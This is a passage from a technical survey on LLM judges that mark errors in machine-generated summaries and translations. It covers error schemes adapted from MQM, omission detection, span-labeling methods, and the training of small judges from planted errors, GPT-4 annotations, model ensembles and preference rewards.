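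The best case for using a translation metric unchanged comes from Mondshine and colleagues. They tested COMET-22 on news summaries in eight languages, comparing each summary only with a human-written one and not with the source article. To get a wider range of quality, they damaged a third of the summaries, for instance by swapping names or adding an unrelated sentence. They grouped the languages into four types and looked at coherence and completeness separately, which gave eight comparisons. COMET had the highest correlation of any metric in four of these, and it beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, used as a direct-scoring judge, in seven. But its correlations were only 0.07 to 0.35, and Gemini 1.0 Pro is a weak judge by current standards. Mondshine and colleagues expect that a metric trained on summaries would do better.

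COMET-22 may keep some of its accuracy because comparing a text with a good reference is useful in many tasks. That would also fit the larger drop for COMETKiwi, which doesn't use one. These results don't show whether an LLM can find errors in a summary, because COMET-22 and COMETKiwi don't mark errors and InstructScore was trained on translation.

### Whether good translation judges are good summary judges

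*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) provides data to check whether developers can choose a judge for summaries by how well it judges translations. The paper tests twelve model settings on WMT's 2023 translations and on SummEval. The settings include large and small open-weight models, GPT-4o-mini, and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

The table shows how closely the ranking of the twelve settings by their results on SummEval matches their ranking on each of the other datasets. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. The right-hand column leaves out the two smallest models, which have 8 billion parameters each.

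| Order on SummEval compared with order on | All 12 settings | Without the two 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| English-to-German translation | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Hebrew-to-English translation | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Eval4NLP, another set of summaries | 0.30 | −0.21 |

Much of the 0.62 rank correlation for Chinese to English comes from the two 8B models, which are last on both datasets. Without them it falls to 0.33. With only ten settings, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Three of the ten are the same model at different levels of effort, so they aren't independent.

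The bottom row makes the low numbers harder to interpret. Eval4NLP and SummEval both contain summaries, and Larionov and colleagues used the same method on both, yet their rankings agree less than those for SummEval and Chinese-to-English translation. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini ranks seventh on SummEval but ties for second on Eval4NLP. One difference is that SummEval's figure averages four qualities, while Eval4NLP has a single quality score. A weak link between translation and SummEval may therefore reflect SummEval's texts and ratings as much as the difference between tasks.

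The study also used a different method for each task. For translation, the models marked errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. For summaries, they scored each quality directly with G-Eval. A model that did well on translations and badly on summaries might be poor at judging summaries, or just better at marking errors than at giving scores. The raw correlations can't be compared between tasks either, because the study used Pearson's r for translations and Kendall's tau for summaries. These differences matter less for the question the study was designed to answer, which was whether reasoning models make better judges.

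### One model with both methods on both tasks

Leiter and Eger come closer to a fair comparison. They used Platypus2-70B, an open-weight model based on Llama 2, to judge both translations and summaries. On each, it marked errors with the GEMBA-MQM prompt and also gave direct scores. These are the Kendall correlations with human judgements from the second phase of the study:

| Texts | Error marking | Direct scoring |
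|---|---|---|
| Eval4NLP translations, three language pairs | 0.27–0.34 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Eval4NLP summaries | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| WMT 2023 translations, three language pairs | 0.19–0.39 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Summaries from Seahorse, a multilingual collection | 0.14 | 0.45 |

On translations, the two methods are fairly close, and error marking does better on two of the six language pairs. On summaries, direct scoring does better than it did on translations, while error marking almost stops working. Noisy human labels can't explain error marking's low scores, because direct scoring predicts the same labels well.

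The comparison still gives direct scoring an advantage. Leiter and Eger started with 720 direct-scoring prompts, kept the nine most promising and reported the best of them for each dataset. They tested only one error-marking prompt, using categories and worked examples that Kocmi and Federmann wrote for translation. The poor result on summaries could therefore come from those categories and examples rather than from marking errors as such. But choosing the best prompt probably doesn't explain the whole gap on summaries, since the same advantage made little difference on translations.

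Leiter and Eger suspect that the error-marking prompt was too complex for their models and that GPT-4 could handle it, though they didn't test this. Complexity alone can't explain the failure on summaries, because Platypus2 coped with the prompt on translations, but a long prompt combined with a long article may have been too much for it. Platypus2 is also far weaker than current models. The results are a good reason to test error marking on summaries before relying on it, but they don't show that a current model with suitable categories would fail.

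### Designing a clean test

A clean test uses the same model and the same procedure on both tasks, and compares each result with the human agreement level for that task. It also runs direct scoring with the same model as a control. In its simplest form there are four results:

| | Translation | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, then scoring | A | B |
| Direct scoring | C | D |

If B is lower than A, the new task may just be harder to judge, in which case D should be lower than C as well. The difference (B − D) − (A − C) shows whether error marking loses more than direct scoring does. On the Eval4NLP data, averaged over the three language pairs, Leiter and Eger's results give A = 0.31, C = 0.33, B = 0.12 and D = 0.55. Error marking is 0.02 below direct scoring on translation and 0.43 below it on summaries, a relative loss of 0.41.

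Before making this comparison, the researcher should divide each result by the human agreement level. Across the 70 language pairs that Almaghout and colleagues tested for translation, the F1 was 0.36 between people and 0.33 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and people, so Gemini reached 92% of the human level. If the F1 on summaries were only 0.20 between people and 0.18 between Gemini and people, Gemini's F1 would have nearly halved, but it would still be at 90% of the human level.

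Human agreement has to be measured on the same texts the judge rated. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's translation ratings correlate with those of native speakers at 0.73 or more in all five languages tested, and compares this with 0.48, a typical correlation between ESA annotators in earlier work. But the 0.48 comes from different translations and annotators. If the new translations vary more in quality, people would probably agree with each other more too, and the judge's lead could shrink or disappear.

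Kulkarni and colleagues' data can supply the direct-scoring half of the test, because the same kinds of raters scored both tasks on the same five-point scale. Of the metrics they ran on both tasks, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest overall correlation with the human scores. Dividing its correlations by the average correlation between the two human raters gives 48% for adequacy and 61% for fluency in translation, and 38% to 43% for the four summary qualities. So direct scoring also lost some accuracy on summaries here, unlike in Leiter and Eger's study. The percentages are rough because the judge's scores were compared with the average of two raters, not with one rater. *LLMs as Span Annotators* has data for the error-marking half. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues gave LLMs and people the same marking task on translations and two other kinds of text.

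The test so far evaluates the procedure, categories and formula together. To separate them, the researcher can repeat the error marking on the new task with three prompts: one with the translation categories, one with categories written for the task, and one that asks only for spans and severities. If the judge does badly with the first prompt and well with the second, the translation categories were the problem. If it does badly with all three, the procedure may not suit the task. Where the new task has human error marks, the researcher should compare the judge's spans with the human ones, as well as comparing the scores.

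Testing the formula needs no further LLM calls, because the researcher can calculate several scores from one list of errors. One candidate is the formula in *MQM-APE*:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor)

Here "critical", "major" and "minor" stand for the number of errors of each severity. The score can't go below −25, so a text with five major errors gets the same score as one with ten. That matters little for a single sentence, which is probably useless in both cases, but it could hide a difference in quality between two-page reports. If the judge's error marks match people's well but its scores don't, the researcher should change the formula before changing the judge.

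Researchers should put equal effort into choosing prompts for both methods, using texts outside the final test. The final texts should preferably have labels that a model can't have seen in training. SummEval has been public since 2020, whereas Larionov and colleagues chose Eval4NLP partly because its human scores aren't online. The test also needs enough texts. Mondshine and colleagues calculated that detecting significant correlations takes about 400 summaries per language, while earlier studies outside English had used 90 to 150. Detecting a difference between two methods, or between two tasks, usually takes more texts.

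## Writing error categories and instructions for a new task

An error scheme specifies which errors the judge should look for, how serious each one is and how to report it. MQM users pick error types from its catalogue and, as the guide *Preliminary Stage* explains, give each one a weight. Developers evaluating summaries or dialogue do much the same, but the catalogue covers translation errors and lacks some of the types they need.

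A person adapting an error-annotation judge to a new task has to choose which qualities matter, turn each one into errors that someone could point to, define severity levels, write rules for doubtful cases and specify the output format.

### From qualities to errors

Which qualities matter depends on who will read the text and why. Suppose the summaries go into a newsletter for residents who won't read the original articles. The summaries need to be accurate, include the main facts and leave out trivia. "Accurate" is too vague to mark, so the developer splits it into three errors an annotator can highlight: a detail that contradicts the article, a claim the article doesn't support, and an opinion presented as fact. A quality belongs in a separate question if nobody can say which words would have to change to improve it.

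Existing schemes can supply ideas for error categories. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024) lists the seven error types used in TofuEval, a collection of annotated summaries, including wrong inferences, opinions stated as fact, and details attached to the wrong person or thing.

*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) introduces PolyTope, an adaptation of MQM for news summaries. In translation, an addition is anything that the source doesn't contain, but PolyTope uses the term for material from the article that the summary didn't need and puts unsupported claims in a separate category. It counts an omission only if the summary lacks a key point.

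These changes affected most of the results. Annotators marked 254 errors in 150 summaries by BART, the best of the ten systems in the study, and 250 of those errors were unneeded or missing content. A judge using the original translation categories would have accepted all the unneeded material and marked every dropped sentence as an omission. BART is an old model, and current ones may make different mistakes.

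### Severities and doubtful cases

Severity should depend on how the error affects the reader. PolyTope instead uses a fixed table that assigns severity based on the error type and the part of the sentence, both chosen by the annotator. An omitted number is critical, an unneeded number is major, and an error in a word like "of" is minor. This leaves less to personal judgement, and the annotators' scores correlated at 0.86 on 20 documents. However, the table gives an omitted drug dose the same severity as an omitted meeting start time.

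Written definitions are more flexible. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had LLMs grade the importance of facts from medical consultations. Without definitions, two models barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18 (kappa corrects for chance, as alpha does). With a written guide, two models reached 0.66. The models and the facts also differed between the two runs, so the guide may not explain the whole increase. An outside clinician who applied the same guide to 12 findings gave 9 of them the same grade and was one grade off on the other 3.

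Many disagreements come from cases that the definitions don't settle. *MQM-Chat* (Li, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) adapts MQM to translated chats and gives reviewers rules for such cases. If a translation leaves out a slang word, the reviewer marks the word or punctuation before the gap. If the same inconsistency appears twice in a sentence, as with a wrong "you" followed by a wrong "yours", the reviewer can mark the second one as neutral.

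The scheme also needs a rule for how much text to mark. Kocmi and colleagues told annotators that highlighting the rough area was enough. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts that ask the judge for the smallest stretch of text that still identifies the error. Either rule can work, but the judge and the human annotators need the same one, because the length of a mark can affect F1. A pilot helps to find such problems. Huang and colleagues ran two pilots before their main annotation, on documents they didn't use again.

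### A worked example

Take a fuller version of the library article:

> At a meeting that began at 6 pm, councillors voted 7–4 to close the town library in June because repairing the roof would cost £2 million. The council leader said the closure would probably be temporary. More than 3,000 residents have signed a petition to keep the library open.

A machine writes this summary for the newsletter:

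> At a meeting that began at 6 pm, councillors has voted to close the 60-year-old library in March. The closure is temporary, and repairing the roof would cost £2 million.

The developer first goes through the MQM categories. The web standards body W3C lists "under-translation" among MQM's accuracy errors, meaning wording that is less specific than the source. She drops this category because summaries have to generalise.

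| MQM category | In the newsletter scheme |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Stays, as "contradicts the article" |
| Addition | Becomes "unsupported claim" |
| Omission | Stays, but only for key facts |
| Grammar, spelling, punctuation | Stay as they are |
| Under-translation | Drops out |
| Untranslated text, local conventions | Drop out, because the article and summary share a language and readership |
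| Terminology | Drops out here, though a medical summary would need it |
| Style | Moves to a separate question |
| None | New: "unneeded detail" |
| None | New: "opinion stated as fact" |

In a translation, leaving out "probably" would count as an omission. She gives the loss of such words a separate category because a summariser can easily drop them when it shortens sentences.

Next she defines the key facts: what the council decided, when the decision takes effect, why the council made it, and how residents have responded. An error is major if the reader would get one of these facts wrong or not learn it. Otherwise it is minor. The marks are then:

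| Marked text | Marked in | Category | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a meeting that began at 6 pm | Summary | Unneeded detail | Minor |
| has | Summary | Grammar | Minor |
| 60-year-old | Summary | Unsupported claim | Minor |
| March | Summary | Contradicts the article | Major |
| is temporary | Summary | Opinion stated as fact | Major |
| because | Article | Omission | Major |
| More than 3,000 residents have signed a petition | Article | Omission | Major |

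The summary mentions the cost of the roof but doesn't present it as the reason for the closure. An annotator could mark that as an omission or as poor organisation, and without a rule might count the same fault twice. Here the reason is a key fact, so the annotator marks an omission. The summary also leaves out the 7–4 vote, but that isn't a key fact, so the annotator doesn't mark an error.

### Errors that leave nothing to highlight

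Marking the article shows where the missing content was, but the judge still has to notice that it's missing. Fox and colleagues tested this on AI-written notes of medical consultations. They took notes they had checked and corrected, then removed, added or altered one fact. They tested whether a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

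Asking the judge to check for completeness, running it eight times or automatically rewriting its prompt didn't make it good enough to use on single notes. Doctors may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught both at about the same rate, although they missed most of each.

The same gap appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three Qwen2.5 models reviewed answer keys with planted mistakes. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers but only 10% to 38% of the missing ones. The model that reached 38% also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct key. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models find removed text much more easily if a placeholder marks each deletion. Placeholders can't be used when judging summaries, because the judge has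 to find the omissions itself.

A better approach is to list the important facts in the source and then look for each one in the output. For the library article, one LLM call would list the decision, date, reason and petition without seeing the summary, and another would check whether the summary contains each fact. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- A series of separate calls flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. It also named the missing fact.
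- One long prompt, with room for the model to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost for a single note.

Both methods still missed most omissions, and both failed when the note repeated the removed fact somewhere else.

The list is only useful if it contains the right facts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were common, to learn which sentences in a medical record clinicians tend to include. The model flags such sentences when a new summary doesn't cover them, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. This method needs old summaries but no error labels.

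*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes a fact that the developer has already chosen in the source, for example from 3,000 residents to 5,000, and measures how much this raises or lowers the probability that a language model gives the same summary. The probability should shift more if the summary mentions the fact. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, and the paper tests it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries.

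Style and organisation need a different solution. If a summary is too formal throughout, marking all of it produces a single span that hides the other errors, and marking every stiff phrase counts one fault many times. The developer can instead ask a separate question, such as "How well does this suit a newsletter for residents, from 1 to 5?", and report the answer next to the error marks. She can do the same for sentences in a confusing order. ESA already allows for such faults because the annotator chooses the final score herself.

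### Correct rankings with misplaced marks

Even with suitable categories, a judge's marks may not match people's. MQM-Chat has seven error types, three of them written for chats. These three cover slang, inconsistency between speakers, and typos or ambiguities that the translation fails to carry over. A translator who silently corrects a typo has therefore made an error, which reverses normal practice.

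Li and colleagues collected 600 Chinese and Japanese chats, had four systems translate each one into English, and hired professional annotators to mark the errors. They put the new categories into the GEMBA-MQM prompt, with three annotated examples, and ran it on GPT-4. The judge ranked 79.17% of system pairs in the same order as people did. Four systems form six pairs, which makes 24 across two languages and two chat lengths. The result matches 19 of those 24, so a single pair would change it by about four points.

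The judge's marks matched human marks much less closely. When a match required overlapping text and the same category, F1 was 0.24 on short Chinese chats and 0.06 on long Japanese ones. The judge also used the "unnatural style" category far more than people did.

A judge can rank systems correctly even if it misses most of their errors, because rankings depend on averages. Suppose system A makes ten errors per chat and system B makes six. A judge that finds 40% of each system's errors and adds two false ones per chat reports an average of 6 for A and 4.4 for B, so it correctly ranks B higher. Wrong categories don't affect the ranking either if the score uses only severities.

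The ranking fails when the judge's mistakes affect one system more than the other. If A's errors are mostly omissions and the judge finds only 10% of them, it reports 3 for A and still 4.4 for B, so the worse system ranks first. A judge that ranked one group of systems well may therefore fail on systems with different faults. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs to check the judge's marks directly.

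People also label the same errors differently under different schemes. Li and colleagues also had annotators mark a quarter of the chats under standard MQM. Depending on the system and the type of chat, 25% to 87% of those errors had a different category under MQM-Chat. In one example, the Chinese original misspelt "there" and the machine translated the typo as "drop". Annotators labelled this a critical mistranslation under standard MQM and a major ambiguity error under MQM-Chat. Scores based on category agreement are therefore hard to compare across schemes, even when people highlight the same words.

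### How many categories the judge should see

A longer list of categories reminds the judge of more possible errors, but it also encourages false alarms. Xu and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B on WMT's 2023 Chinese-to-English data, counting individual words:

| Error types in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed list | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Fixed short list | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
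| Fixed full list | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| List chosen for each translation | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Both fixed lists did worse than no detailed list. In the last row, small trained classifiers first skip translations that look correct. For the rest, they pick up to three of MQM's seven main categories and set how many detailed error types to show. A sentence full of dates and prices, for example, might get the error types for numbers and currency formats.

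Xu and colleagues trained these classifiers on human error marks from WMT, but a new task usually has no such marks. They also tried a version without training, in which Qwen3-8B chose the error types itself and then looked for errors. Its F1 was 0.30 on Chinese to English and 0.21 on English to German, where it did no better than without a detailed list. A developer without labels might do better to start with a few broad categories and add more only when they catch real errors. Popov and colleagues' results also suggest giving a sample error with each definition.

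The category list also limits what the judge reports. In one analysis, the judge assigned 1,773 categories, and all but 15 came from the list it had received. An "other" category, which MQM-Chat's prompt includes, lets the judge report errors that the developer didn't foresee.

### How the judge points to an error

An LLM writes new text and can't highlight the old, so it needs some other way to show where an error is. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared the main options:

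- Tagging: the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the error.
- Giving positions: the model reports that the error runs from, say, character 87 to character 92.
- Quoting: the model repeats only the wrong words, and a program searches for them in the text.

They tested these on four tasks: finding names of people, places and organisations; finding grammar errors by English learners; finding translation errors under ESA; and an artificial task with many repeated words. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-5-mini. A mark counted as correct only if both its label and its position were right.

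| Method | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Positions | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Positions, with numbers added to the text | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Quoting | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Quoting, with an occurrence number | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Plain positions did worst on names, grammar and translation errors, which fits the wrong character positions that Almaghout and colleagues had to ignore. LLMs process text in chunks and cannot directly count characters. Writing a number before each word helps, but it makes the text harder to read. Quoting fails when the model changes the words it copies, for instance by turning "Saint - Gaudens" into "Saint-Gaudens". A quote is also ambiguous if the words occur more than once, so Semin and colleagues had the model add which occurrence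 it was quoting.

Tagging gave the most consistent results across the five models tested, but it takes more output tokens because the model has to reproduce the whole text. For translation errors, tagging and quoting scored almost the same. Even when the severity didn't have to match, F1 for both rose only to about 0.27, so most of the difficulty was in marking the right words.

Semin and colleagues also developed LogitMatch, which prevents a model from quoting anything that isn't in the text. It raised Qwen3-8B's F1 on grammar errors from 0.12 to 0.17 but made no real difference on translation errors. It works only if the developer can control how the model selects each word, so it can't be used with GPT-5-mini.

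The rest of the output also needs a fixed format. Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, point out that the GEMBA-MQM prompt never describes its format and uses "categories" for both error types and severities. About 10% of GPT-4's answers and 85% of those from the small model Gemma-3-4B had formatting errors. Minor changes to the code that read the answers could noticeably change the results from the same answers.

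Strict formats can make the judge worse. When Jawade and Wolfe required JSON, a common data format, instead of free text, accuracy at ranking systems fell by about 2 to 4 points for all four models. Semin and colleagues suggest this happens because a strict format prevents some models from working through the problem before they answer. Models that reason separately before answering avoid this loss of accuracy.

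For the newsletter, the developer could let the judge reason first and then return one JSON record per error. Each record would contain the quoted words, which occurrence of those words is meant, whether they come from the summary or the article, and the error's category and severity. A program can reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the text. Quoting works particularly well for omissions, because tagging them would mean copying out the whole article.

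## Training a judge without human error labels

A developer can use a large LLM as a judge with only an error scheme and a prompt. But she may want a small judge on her own computers because she has millions of texts to check or can't send them to another company. Commercial models also change or disappear, as Kartáč and colleagues point out, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. However, small models are poor judges until someone trains them. On SummEval, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B has an average correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings.

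Training a judge takes thousands of texts with their errors marked. WMT provides these for translation. For other tasks, researchers have used LLMs to insert errors into texts or mark existing ones, or have tried simpler human judgements instead.

### Planting errors in correct texts

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, had GPT-4 write texts with known errors:

1. They collected 10,000 correct sentences for each kind of task. For translation, GPT-4 supplied the sentences, which covered 100 subject areas.
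2. For each sentence, a prompt told GPT-4 how many errors to add and gave their types and severities. GPT-4 returned a damaged sentence, with the place of each error and an explanation. It also reworded the original to serve as a reference, so that the small model couldn't find errors just by looking for changed words.
3. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to list the errors when given the damaged sentence and the reference.
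4. The trained model annotated real outputs, several times each. GPT-4 checked these annotations for ten kinds of fault, such as quoting words that aren't in the text. The researchers then trained the model again on the best annotation of each text.

The last step checks four fields for each error: type, location, severity and explanation. A false alarm counts as four wrong fields, and a wrong severity counts as one. An annotation that lists four errors has 16 fields, so one false alarm and one wrong severity give it a score of 11/16.

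The main advantage of planted errors is that nobody has to label them by hand. For the newsletter, the developer could give an LLM a correct summary of the library article and ask it to add one major factual error. If the LLM changes "June" to "March", she already knows what a judge should mark. Planting errors is particularly useful for omissions, which LLM judges often miss. She can delete the mention of the petition from the summary and know what is missing.

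The labels are right only if the LLM follows its instructions, though. Xu and colleagues print a sample in which GPT-4 was prompted to make a major grammar error. It instead changed a statement that too much detail overwhelms the reader to say that too much detail bores the reader. This changes the meaning but is grammatical, yet it is still labeled as a grammar error.

Planted errors may also differ from those real systems make. An LLM asked to insert a factual error can swap a date or a name, while a real summary may join two true facts into a false claim. Xu and colleagues added the fourth step partly for this reason.

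The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings. BLEURT is a metric trained on human ratings, and BERTScore compares a text with its reference without such training.

| Task | InstructScore | BLEURT | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Descriptions of database facts (WebNLG) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Image captions | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
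| Turning keywords into a line of dialogue (BAGEL) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

InstructScore had no training data for the BAGEL task, so its small lead there is encouraging, although the test has only 202 texts. In a fifth task, systems had to write a sentence containing given words. InstructScore matched human judgments in 58% of comparisons on this task, while BLEURT matched them in 40%.

All of these texts are short and have a reference to compare them with. Jiang and colleagues found that InstructScore's correlation on summaries was only about half as high as on translations. They also measured a lower correlation on WebNLG, 0.30. Xu and colleagues had trained a separate version for each kind of input, so part of the difference may come from which version Jiang and colleagues used.

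Three people checked the annotations of 100 translations and found that the second round of training had raised the share of correct fields from 77% to 88%. The correlation between the judge's scores and human scores stayed at 0.40, so that correlation alone would not have shown the improvement.

Planted errors can also help test a judge. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) describes prompts that tell an LLM to damage a text to a chosen degree. For translations, one level adds an obvious grammar mistake such as "he go", another replaces a single word with a plausible wrong one, and a third changes the meaning of the whole sentence. A good judge should score the worse versions lower. For summaries, the prompts require the damaged version to stay fluent and within 10% of the original length. The length limit stops a judge from using length as a clue, but it also prevents the LLM from simply deleting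 a fact, so plain omissions need a separate test.

### Marking errors in real outputs

Jiang and colleagues started from texts that real systems had produced and had GPT-4 find the errors. Their judge, TIGERScore, took five steps:

1. They gathered outputs from more than 50 systems on 23 datasets. These covered summarisation, translation, data-to-text, long answers to questions, maths problems and following instructions. When they generated outputs themselves, they sampled five and favoured the ones that an automatic metric rated low, since those probably had more errors.
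2. GPT-4 saw the input, the output, a reference and definitions of three or four qualities. It listed each error with its place, an explanation, a correction and a penalty between 0.5 and 5.
3. To cover rarer errors, GPT-4 also wrote flawed outputs on request, much as it did for InstructScore.
4. Simple rules removed about 35% of the annotations, for instance because the marked words weren't in the text. They also removed explanations that relied on the reference, which the finished judge wouldn't see. GPT-4 then reviewed the rest, which removed about another 15%.
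5. The researchers trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the remaining 42,484 annotations.

Training on both real outputs and planted errors gave the 7B version an average correlation about 20% higher than training on real outputs alone and 31% higher than training on planted errors alone. On data-to-text and stories, however, the mixture did slightly worse than the better single source.

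The first three columns of numbers below show Kendall correlations multiplied by 100. For the next column, experts read 50 annotations per task and checked the explanation of each error. The last column shows how often the judge found no errors in a reference text.

| Task | TIGERScore 13B | GPT-4 | Untrained Llama 2 13B | Explanations experts accepted | References with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
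| Summarisation | 31.3 | 29.3 | 25.2 | 67% | 48% |
| Translation | 36.5 | 35.4 | 11.8 | 68% | 21% |
| Data-to-text | 36.4 | 32.3 | 23.5 | 48% | 23% |
| Long answers | 33.2 | 35.9 | 16.0 | 69% | 95% |
| Maths problems | 21.6 | 46.6 | 1.1 | 60% | 25% |
| Following instructions | 41.8 | 49.5 | 19.5 | 36% | 86% |
| Story writing | 35.3 | 25.7 | 21.5 | 69% | 46% |

TIGERScore averages 33.7, close to GPT-4's 36.4 and twice the untrained model's average. It also does well on stories, which weren't among its training tasks. Training helps only a little on summaries, where the untrained model already reached 25.2.

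The result for long answers does not measure agreement with people, because GPT-4 supplied both the ratings in that test and the annotations used to train TIGERScore. Even so, GPT-4 prompted as a judge reached only 35.9 against those ratings, so its judgements depend a good deal on the prompt.

Experts accepted 64% of the explanations overall. They rated 70.8% of the annotations at least 3 out of 5, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the explanations' accuracy, but only 51% got a 4 or a 5. TIGERScore's scores agree with human ratings about as well on data-to-text as on translation, yet experts rejected 21 of its 40 data-to-text explanations. The 36% for instructions is very rough because the sample had only 14 explanations.

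Running a judge on reference texts is an easy way to look for false alarms, because it needs no error labels. The 13B model gave a perfect score to 48% of the reference summaries and 21% of the reference translations. Most deductions were small, with 97% of the summaries and 84% of the translations losing less than 2 points. Some of these deductions may be fair, since people make mistakes in references too. The model did worse on maths, where three-quarters of the correct solutions lost 2 points or more.

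A judge that never marks an error would give every reference a perfect score in this test, so the 95% for long answers could come from a judge that overlooks errors.

TIGERScore's training may have encouraged false alarms. GPT-4 found the errors using a reference, but TIGERScore has to find them without one. The filter removed explanations that relied on the reference, but not errors that GPT-4 would have missed without it. TIGERScore may therefore have learned to report errors that it cannot check.

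### Combining several open models

InstructScore and TIGERScore both depend on GPT-4. Kartáč and colleagues built OpeNLGauge entirely from models that anyone can download:

1. They collected outputs from more than 100 systems on 15 datasets, covering summaries, data-to-text, dialogue, stories and answers to questions. Each text came with one quality to judge, such as coherence.
2. Five models marked errors in each text, with an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5 for each error, and then chose an overall rating. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Command R+ and Mistral with 27 to 123 billion parameters.
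3. A sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, merged the five lists. The overall score was the average of the five ratings.
4. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 38,000 of these merged annotations. This took six hours on one graphics card.

The merging step mostly removes duplicates. The sixth model is prompted to combine marks for the same problem, keep the highest severity and report at most eight errors. Two models don't have to agree on an error, so a false alarm from one model can remain in the merged list.

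A filter leaves out a model's whole list if its rating is at least two standard deviations and at least one point from the average. With five ratings, one can be two standard deviations away only if the other four are identical, so the filter will rarely apply.

The table compares OpeNLGauge with human ratings on four collections. QAGS contains news summaries that people checked sentence by sentence for factual consistency. TopicalChat contains chatbot replies, and Wiki-DA contains simplified sentences. The figures are averages of Spearman correlations, except for Wiki-DA, where they are Pearson correlations.

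| Texts | OpeNLGauge, six models | OpeNLGauge, trained 8B model | Same 8B model untrained | TIGERScore | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| SummEval | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| TopicalChat | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Wiki-DA | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.41 | – | – |

Training closes about 90% of the gap between the untrained 8B model and the six models on three of the four collections, and 78% on TopicalChat. One of the three is Wiki-DA, a text simplification collection, even though the training data included no simplification. On Wiki-DA, the trained 8B model also beat LENS, a metric made for simplification, which reached 0.74.

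On TopicalChat, the small model trailed the six models most on groundedness, which is whether a reply uses the facts that the chatbot received. The training data didn't include this quality, and the small model's correlation was 0.54, against 0.70 for the six models. On the other three qualities, it was only 0.04 to 0.06 behind. A developer whose scheme includes an unusual quality should probably add training examples for it.

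The results on stories are weaker. ROUGE-1, which only counts the words a story shares with a reference, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 for the six-model version of OpeNLGauge and 0.48 for the small-model version. Both versions had slightly higher Spearman correlations than ROUGE-1.

Themis, a metric that gives a rating and a short comment but marks no spans, predicts human scores best overall. It was trained on human ratings as well as the output of a commercial LLM, so its lead doesn't show that marking errors is a handicap. OpeNLGauge used neither source and still came close on summaries. On TopicalChat, Themis was clearly ahead of OpeNLGauge, and GPT-4 prompted for a score did even better, at 0.75.

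Correlations don't show whether the marked errors are real, so Kartáč and colleagues also asked five experts to check them. The texts were 40 basketball game reports written from tables of statistics, a subject that none of the judges had been trained on.

| | OpeNLGauge, six models | OpeNLGauge, trained 8B model | TIGERScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 366 | 308 | 65 |
| Valid marks | 83% | 72% | 32% |
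| Correct explanations | 63% | 39% | 38% |

TIGERScore's 32% mainly reflects its trouble locating errors. In 42 of its 65 reports, it gave no location for the error, although 17 of those 42 had a correct explanation. Experts found only two cases where it marked correct text as an error. It also reported far fewer errors.

The 8B model learned to mark errors better than it learned to explain them. An editor could use its marks to see where to look but shouldn't rely on its explanations. The experts checked only what each system reported, so their check doesn't show how many errors the systems missed.

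### Learning from preferences

People find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to mark every error. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained a judge on comparisons of this kind. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and about 60,000 pairs of translations. In each round, the model reads a source text with two translations, writes an analysis of their accuracy, fluency and completeness, and scores each from 0 to 100. It then receives a reward:

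- If it ranks the two translations differently from people, the reward is 0.
- If it ranks them correctly, the reward is 1 − βψ, where ψ grows with the distance between its scores and the human scores, and β is a constant.

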